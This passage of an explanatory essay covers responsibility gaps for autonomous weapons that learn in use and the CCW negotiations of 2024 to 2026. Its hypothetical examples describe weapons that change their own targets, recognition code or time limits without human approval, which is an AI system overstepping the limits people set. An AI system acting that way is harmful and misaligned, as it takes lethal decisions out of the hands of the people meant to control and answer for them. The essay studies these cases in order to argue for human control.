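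The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that properly programmed machines could behave more ethically than soldiers in some situations. The machines don't act out of fear for their own lives, and they can use more information faster. If he is right, refusing to use them could lead to more civilian deaths. But this doesn't answer Sparrow's question, since a weapon could kill fewer civilians and still leave nobody responsible for the deaths it caused.

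### Blame for the decision to deploy

The most natural reply to both philosophers is that somebody decided to use the weapon. If commanders know that a system may change in ways they can't predict, but still send it to a place full of civilians, they have risked other people's lives. The weapon's unpredictability is a poor excuse because it makes their decision worse.

The philosopher Peter Königs holds that a manufacturer, programmer or operator whose carelessness leads to harm is blameworthy, however autonomous the machine is. Marc Champagne (2025) objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that the actions of a truly autonomous robot no longer have a causal link to the people who made it. If such a robot murdered somebody, he thinks, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it.

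That may be true of the kind of robot Champagne has in mind, one with something like free will, though he agrees that nobody has built one. It isn't true of a weapon that learns, because its behaviour depends on the starting model, the learning algorithm, the limits and where it is used. People choose all of these, even if they can't predict the result. Champagne also accepts that people can refuse to release such a robot, which is enough to support most of the reply.

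Even if the designers, testers and commanders all take every reasonable precaution, a weapon may still learn something terrible. Two philosophers, Simpson and Müller, compare such cases to the collapse of a well-built bridge, for which society accepts that nobody is to blame if the engineers made the risk as low as was technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) find this comparison too hasty in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care for a learning system. One could reasonably say that letting a weapon learn new targets without review falls below any acceptable standard. Weapons also differ from bridges because they are built to kill people and face an enemy trying to make them fail.

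### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and his colleague Ryan Tonkens proposed another way to close the gap, in which a person accepts blame in advance for whatever the machine does. A general might sign a statement that she will answer for any unlawful attack by a certain weapon during a six-month deployment, including attacks that result from its learning. Victims would then know whom to hold responsible. The general would also have a strong reason to ask hard questions before signing, and to refuse if the answers were poor. In his 2025 paper, Champagne argues that companies will put safety first, or severely limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences for bad outcomes.

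This makes a lot of sense as an incentive but is less convincing as an account of guilt. If the general did everything right and couldn't have foreseen the attack, her signature doesn't make her a murderer, and a criminal court shouldn't convict her only because she volunteered. An armed force might also make a scapegoat of a junior officer who is in no position to refuse to sign.

The proposal would work better if the person who accepts responsibility also has the authority to stop the deployment or turn off the learning. The acceptance should probably lapse after a fixed time or a large change in the system's behaviour, so that the person has to reconsider it. Otherwise, a general who accepted responsibility for version 4 could end up responsible for a weapon that behaves quite differently.

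### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias treated several problems as one. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can go missing for its own reasons. Applied to a weapon that learns in use, their distinction looks like this:

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the harm | The weapon learns to attack buses, and nobody could have predicted it | Deciding beforehand who may permit learning, and what they must know first |
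| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | An operator can't tell her commander why the weapon chose a bus | Logs, training, and rules that people can read |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A contractor keeps the learning algorithm secret from investigators | Contracts that give investigators access |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can act on it | Testers find a fault, but nobody tells the crews | A duty to report faults, and time and authority to object |

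The remedies don't substitute for each other. A general who accepts blame in advance may close the first gap, but she still can't explain why the weapon attacked the bus. With a perfect log, investigators may be able to explain the attack without finding that anybody did wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a single technical or legal tool to solve everything. They suggest designing the arrangement of people, organisations and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits people's abilities. Their 2021 article only outlines how this would work.

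They also point out that these gaps in responsibility can arise in systems that don't learn. When a harm results from small contributions by many people, it can be hard to blame any one of them, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. With Patriot, for example, developers did not fully fix the classification errors, trainers relied on drills, the Army assigned inexperienced staff, and the crews trusted the machine. If a system learned in use, the enemy and the surroundings would also shape the result, and it would be harder to reconstruct who contributed what.

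The fourth gap seems the most useful for an armed force to work on, because closing it can prevent the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully, but lack the training to do so or can't resist pressure from their superiors. An operator who has a stop button but expects to be punished for using it is in much the same position.

### The state's responsibility

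The law holds states responsible whether or not an individual can be blamed. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare contains much the same rule. Soldiers' use of a weapon that learns is an act of the armed forces, so a state can't escape responsibility by arguing that the weapon changed itself.

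Criminal guilt is harder to establish, because a conviction for a war crime generally requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough. A commander who sincerely and reasonably expected the weapon to attack only tanks would probably not be guilty if it learned to attack buses. The state might then owe compensation even though no individual had committed a crime.

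State responsibility also has a gap, because it requires a violation of the law. An attack that kills civilians by mistake may be lawful if the attackers took all feasible precautions. But a state that fielded a weapon whose effects it couldn't foresee would have trouble showing that it took those precautions, especially if the weapon was known to be highly unpredictable.

Victims may find it difficult to hold a state responsible. Foreign states are usually immune in national courts, so compensation often depends on the attacking state or on pressure from other governments. The attacking state also holds any logs the weapon kept.

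## What states have agreed about weapons that modify themselves

No treaty contains a rule written specifically for weapons that modify themselves. Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The talks have produced several clauses relevant to weapons that learn, but none is binding.

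### China's five characteristics

In 2018 China submitted a paper that described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics, which Lawfare quotes:

- Lethality.
- Autonomy: nobody intervenes or controls the weapon at any point in its task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effect: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
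- Evolution: by interacting with its environment, the weapon learns and expands its capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

China repeated the list in *CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6* (2022), which suggested that states could follow the example of the CCW protocol banning lasers designed to blind people. The suggestion applied only to weapons with all five characteristics, which excludes almost all weapons.

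| Weapon | Characteristic it lacks |
|---|---|
| A landmine | It doesn't learn |
| A drone that learns to attack new kinds of vehicle and has a working recall signal | People can stop it |
| The same drone without a recall signal | It attacks only vehicles, so it doesn't kill regardless of target |

An armed force has little reason to build a weapon with all five characteristics, because nobody could stop it from attacking its own side. The phrase "exceeding human expectations" is also hard to apply. If the designers warn that their weapon might learn almost anything, one could argue that nothing it learns exceeds their expectations. The People's Republic of China's *Working Paper* (2022) introduces the list with "include but not limited to", so there may be other characteristics. If a weapon must have all of them, a longer list would cover even fewer weapons.

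*China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the definition an extremely high threshold for regulation. Chinese delegates interviewed for the article disagreed that the definition was narrow. They thought rapid progress could soon produce weapons without any human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. Even so, the definition would not have covered the more likely problem of a weapon that people can switch off but that has learned to attack the wrong things.

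China's support for a ban was also limited to the use of such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among 40 countries that had called for new law, but with the note "on use only". Under such a ban, a state could still develop and store these weapons.

### The draft of December 2025

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), addressed learning much more directly than China's papers had. States had reached provisional consensus on its wording, but no part was final until they agreed on the whole text. They also had not decided whether the result would be a treaty.

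Three of its provisions matter most for weapons that modify themselves.

Paragraph III.2 prohibits the use of a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The test depends on the circumstances of use, so a weapon that learns might pass it in an empty stretch of sea and fail it in a town. The paragraph applies whatever made the weapon unpredictable, whether learning, a rewritten program or bad design.

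Under paragraph III.7.C, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". This expressly covers changes made through "real-time machine learning".

Under paragraph IV.2, states should ensure that somebody reviews a weapon for compliance with IHL if further development or a modification significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. This goes further than the general duty under Article 36 to review new weapons, because it names the functions where a change should lead to a review. It also makes no exception for changes that a weapon makes to itself. But it doesn't clearly require the review before the changed weapon attacks anything. The section applies before deployment and "as applicable" during the rest of the weapon's life, so a government could argue that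 a review after the mission is enough.

Only the first of these provisions is a prohibition. The other two use "should", which diplomats generally choose to avoid creating a duty.

### What the mission-parameters clause covers

The "mission parameters" in this clause are the limits that people set for an operation, not the numbers in a learned model. The clause doesn't forbid a weapon from adjusting those numbers, so long as the limits stay the same.

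The draft doesn't define mission parameters, but the paragraph just before the clause gives a good idea of what they might be. It tells states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out by itself. An order to attack at most three tanks, within one map square and before six in the evening, would set all four limits.

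Machine learning is only an example in the clause, so the clause also covers other kinds of self-modification. A weapon that rewrote its own program to extend its time limit would violate the clause, as would one that learned to ignore the limit. The same should be true of a weapon that extended its limit through a genetic search run overnight between missions, even though that is not real-time learning.

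"Human intervention" is vague. It might mean that an officer examines and approves each change, or that an operator has ten seconds to object before the change takes effect. The second would give much weaker protection if the operator is busy.

The vaguest word is "significantly". Suppose a weapon is allowed to search within 10 kilometres of a point and extends this radius by 1% every hour. No single step looks significant, but after 24 hours the radius is 12.7 kilometres and the search area is 61% larger. The clause doesn't specify whether to compare the weapon with its original orders or with its orders an hour ago, but only the original orders make sense, since the commander approved those.

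The size of a change is also a poor guide to its danger. If the weapon extends its radius by 200 metres, the change is only 2%, but the added area may contain a hospital. Halving the radius to stay away from a village is a large change, and probably a welcome one. Read literally, the clause would restrict the second change more than the first.

The chair kept revising the text after December. At an online consultation on 28 January, he presented changes to observers, who include states outside the convention, international organisations and campaigners (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

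In the session on 3 September, he explained that his revised draft used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" is somewhat better, since lawyers use it for changes that matter to a decision, whatever their size. Extending the search area by 200 metres to include a hospital would be material. But somebody still has to know that the hospital is there, and the weapon or its operator has to recognise the change as material before it takes effect.

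### What changed before the final report

A draft from July 2026 was stricter than the December text in some respects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed a paragraph in it requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. None of these four words had appeared in the December draft. The July version of the mission-parameters clause also seems to have been clearer. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from 1 September, summarised it as an assurance that only a human can change the system's "target and mission parameters". If the draft named targets separately, nobody could exempt the choice of target by arguing that it was not a mission parameter.

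The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also no longer mentions design and development, or ethical considerations, and it refers only to international humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to international law in general.

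The practical effect of losing the four words depends on the rest of the text. Human Rights Watch notes that the report still restricts weapons that can't comply with IHL and still treats human control and judgement as necessary for compliance. If users must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, they need a fairly predictable weapon, whether or not the report uses that word. One delegation had said during the September talks that the terms were difficult because they have separate technical meanings. Another automatic transcript from the United Nations records its view that a system needed to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. This position is reasonable because nobody can explain every output of a large neural network.

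Traceability is harder to replace, especially for a weapon that modifies itself. If an ordinary weapon strikes a bus, investigators can examine another weapon of the same version. If a self-modifying weapon has rewritten its program since the strike, or was destroyed in it, the version that selected the bus as a target may no longer exist, so investigators need a record of each change and when it took effect. States still have general duties to investigate possible war crimes, but these don't require manufacturers to build weapons that keep such a record.

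Removing the references to design and development matters for a similar reason. Designers decide whether a weapon can change its own program, and which parts it can change, long before a commander receives it. A rule about use can forbid the commander to switch the learning on, but it can't provide a protected stop routine if nobody designed one.

Human Rights Watch does not list the mission-parameters clause among the deletions, and Türkiye still referred to it, as paragraph 36D, a few hours before the report was adopted. Türkiye also referred to a paragraph on legal reviews. Neither Human Rights Watch nor IANS quotes the final wording of these two paragraphs. The official report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, would show whether the clause ended up with "significantly", "materially" or neither.

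One of the chair's explanations could also become important for systems that learn. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the last day's meeting, he put on record that the report's description of these weapons depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. Suppose a missile can attack only targets chosen by an operator, and a later software change lets it choose its own. On the chair's reading, it would then count as an autonomous weapon even if its designers never intended this.

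### Türkiye's reading

Türkiye told the meeting that it could join the consensus subject to certain understandings. One was that paragraph 36D does not rule out autonomous functions that stay within mission parameters a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Türkiye also said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

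This reading is surely right for navigation, since a rule that made drones ask permission before flying around a storm would serve no purpose. Self-protection is more complicated, because a drone can protect itself from a missile by destroying the launcher as well as by dodging. If people authorised it to attack tanks and it learns to attack launchers too, it has added a type of target and exceeded its orders, even if the attack is called self-protection. Türkiye's own condition, that the function stays within authorised parameters, should exclude this case. A government that wanted more freedom might still authorise "self-protection" in general terms and leave the weapon to determine what that includes.

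Türkiye added that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I and didn't want the report to suggest that the protocol's rules bind it. The chair had already softened the wording on reviews to accommodate states with different obligations. Two countries could therefore accept the same paragraph even though only one of them might review a weapon again after it had learned something new.

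### Three systems under the clause

Three imaginary weapons help illustrate the differences between the provisions. Each is set to attack tanks inside a 20-by-20-kilometre square for two hours. The comparison uses the December text because it is the only one whose wording is known.

The first weapon learns to fly better, for example by adjusting its path when strong winds push it off course, or by flying lower, where jamming is weaker. The clause allows this because the weapon's targets, area and time limit stay the same. If it extended its time limit by ten minutes because a detour took longer, it would be changing a mission parameter by 8%, and someone would have to decide whether this was significant. The easiest way to avoid that argument is to store the time limit where the learning program can't alter it.

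After several missions, the second weapon has destroyed few tanks, so it adds fuel trucks to its list of permitted targets. This is the clearest violation of the clause. The weapon changed the type of target that people had chosen, and the change is significant in any ordinary sense of the word, since fuel trucks may be civilian. The weapon would also need a new review under IV.2, and using it would probably violate III.2 if its users couldn't foresee the change.

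The third weapon doesn't change its ordered target type (tanks), area or time limit, but it rewrites the code that recognises tanks. The new code identifies any large tracked vehicle as a tank, including bulldozers and some harvesters. Read literally, the clause allows this change, but it puts people near the weapon in as much danger as adding bulldozers to the target list would.

| Weapon | Mission parameters (III.7.C) | Effects (III.2) | New review (IV.2) |
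|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its flight path | Allowed within the area and time limit | Normally no problem | Only if the effects change significantly |
| Adds fuel trucks to its targets | Not allowed without human intervention | Use prohibited if people can't foresee and limit the effects | Yes |
| Rewrites its recognition code | Allowed if "tanks" means the word in the order | Use prohibited if people can't foresee and limit the effects | Yes, if the impact is significant, but possibly too late |

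A supporter of the clause could reply that the type of target is whatever the weapon accepts as a target in practice. If it starts to accept bulldozers, it has modified its mission parameters, even though the word in the order is the same. This reading is better because it follows the clause's purpose. But every recogniser makes some mistakes, and almost any learning changes which objects it gets wrong. Any change in the recogniser could therefore count as a change in the mission parameters, and the word "significantly" has to separate harmless changes from dangerous ones. Somebody would need to set a threshold and measure the changed recogniser against it before the next attack.

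States could close the gap by applying the ban on unapproved changes to the functions named in IV.2: target identification, selection and engagement. A weapon could then still learn to fly, but it couldn't change how it recognises or chooses targets until a person had approved the new version. This would rule out most learning by target recognisers while they are in use. There is no good public evidence that any fielded weapon learns in this way, so armed forces might have to give up little today. Governments that hope to use such weapons later would probably resist the change.

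### The mandate of November 2026

The September report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which is held every five years and met in Geneva from 16 November. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

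The conference instead agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". According to Anews, the group of experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or have some other legal status. The states could therefore end up with a treaty, a political declaration or nothing.

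By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. But the CCW works by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, an article relaying The Guardian's coverage, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberately dragging out the talks but said the American delegation was looking for a statement that everybody could accept. The United States still didn't want a binding treaty, and neither did Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, according to the same article. China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one.

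### Whether existing law is enough

Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that nobody had given a convincing reason to add restrictions before problems arise. It also thinks such weapons can reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

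The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that American delegates argued against a standard of "human control" in March 2025 and again in March 2026. They said that existing international humanitarian law doesn't require it and that it could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. They proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In the American view, the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon, the mission and even the particular function within the weapon.

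The three imaginary weapons support this last point. Human approval matters far more for changes to what a drone attacks than for changes to how it flies. But this is a reason to write precise rules for particular functions rather than to leave the rules out. "Good faith" is also a weak standard for a weapon that learns, because a commander can sincerely believe that the weapon still recognises tanks as well as it did in last month's test and be wrong.

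Russia's argument has some force on III.2. The ICRC itself describes the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects as a way to implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A state that already reads the law this way would gain little from seeing it repeated. But states and lawyers read the law differently. Some would review a weapon continuously as it learns, and others only after a material change. Austria warned at the same meeting that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and it asked for a protocol to distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

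The ICRC wants binding rules that go beyond existing law. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out attacks on a bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The restriction would also make learning less dangerous, because target-recognition software would not have to learn how people are using an object. It would not help if the software learned to mistake a bulldozer for a tank.

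Austria also argued that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle the open questions. The chair's switch to "material" suggests that Austria is partly right. Delegates can keep replacing one word with another for years, because they have to decide what a word means only when the text will bind them. But the governments most likely to build these weapons will not accept a binding text they consider unworkable, and the consensus rule lets any one of them block it.

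States that want a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. A separate treaty could contain a much stricter clause on self-modification, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The United States and Russia stayed out of both earlier treaties.
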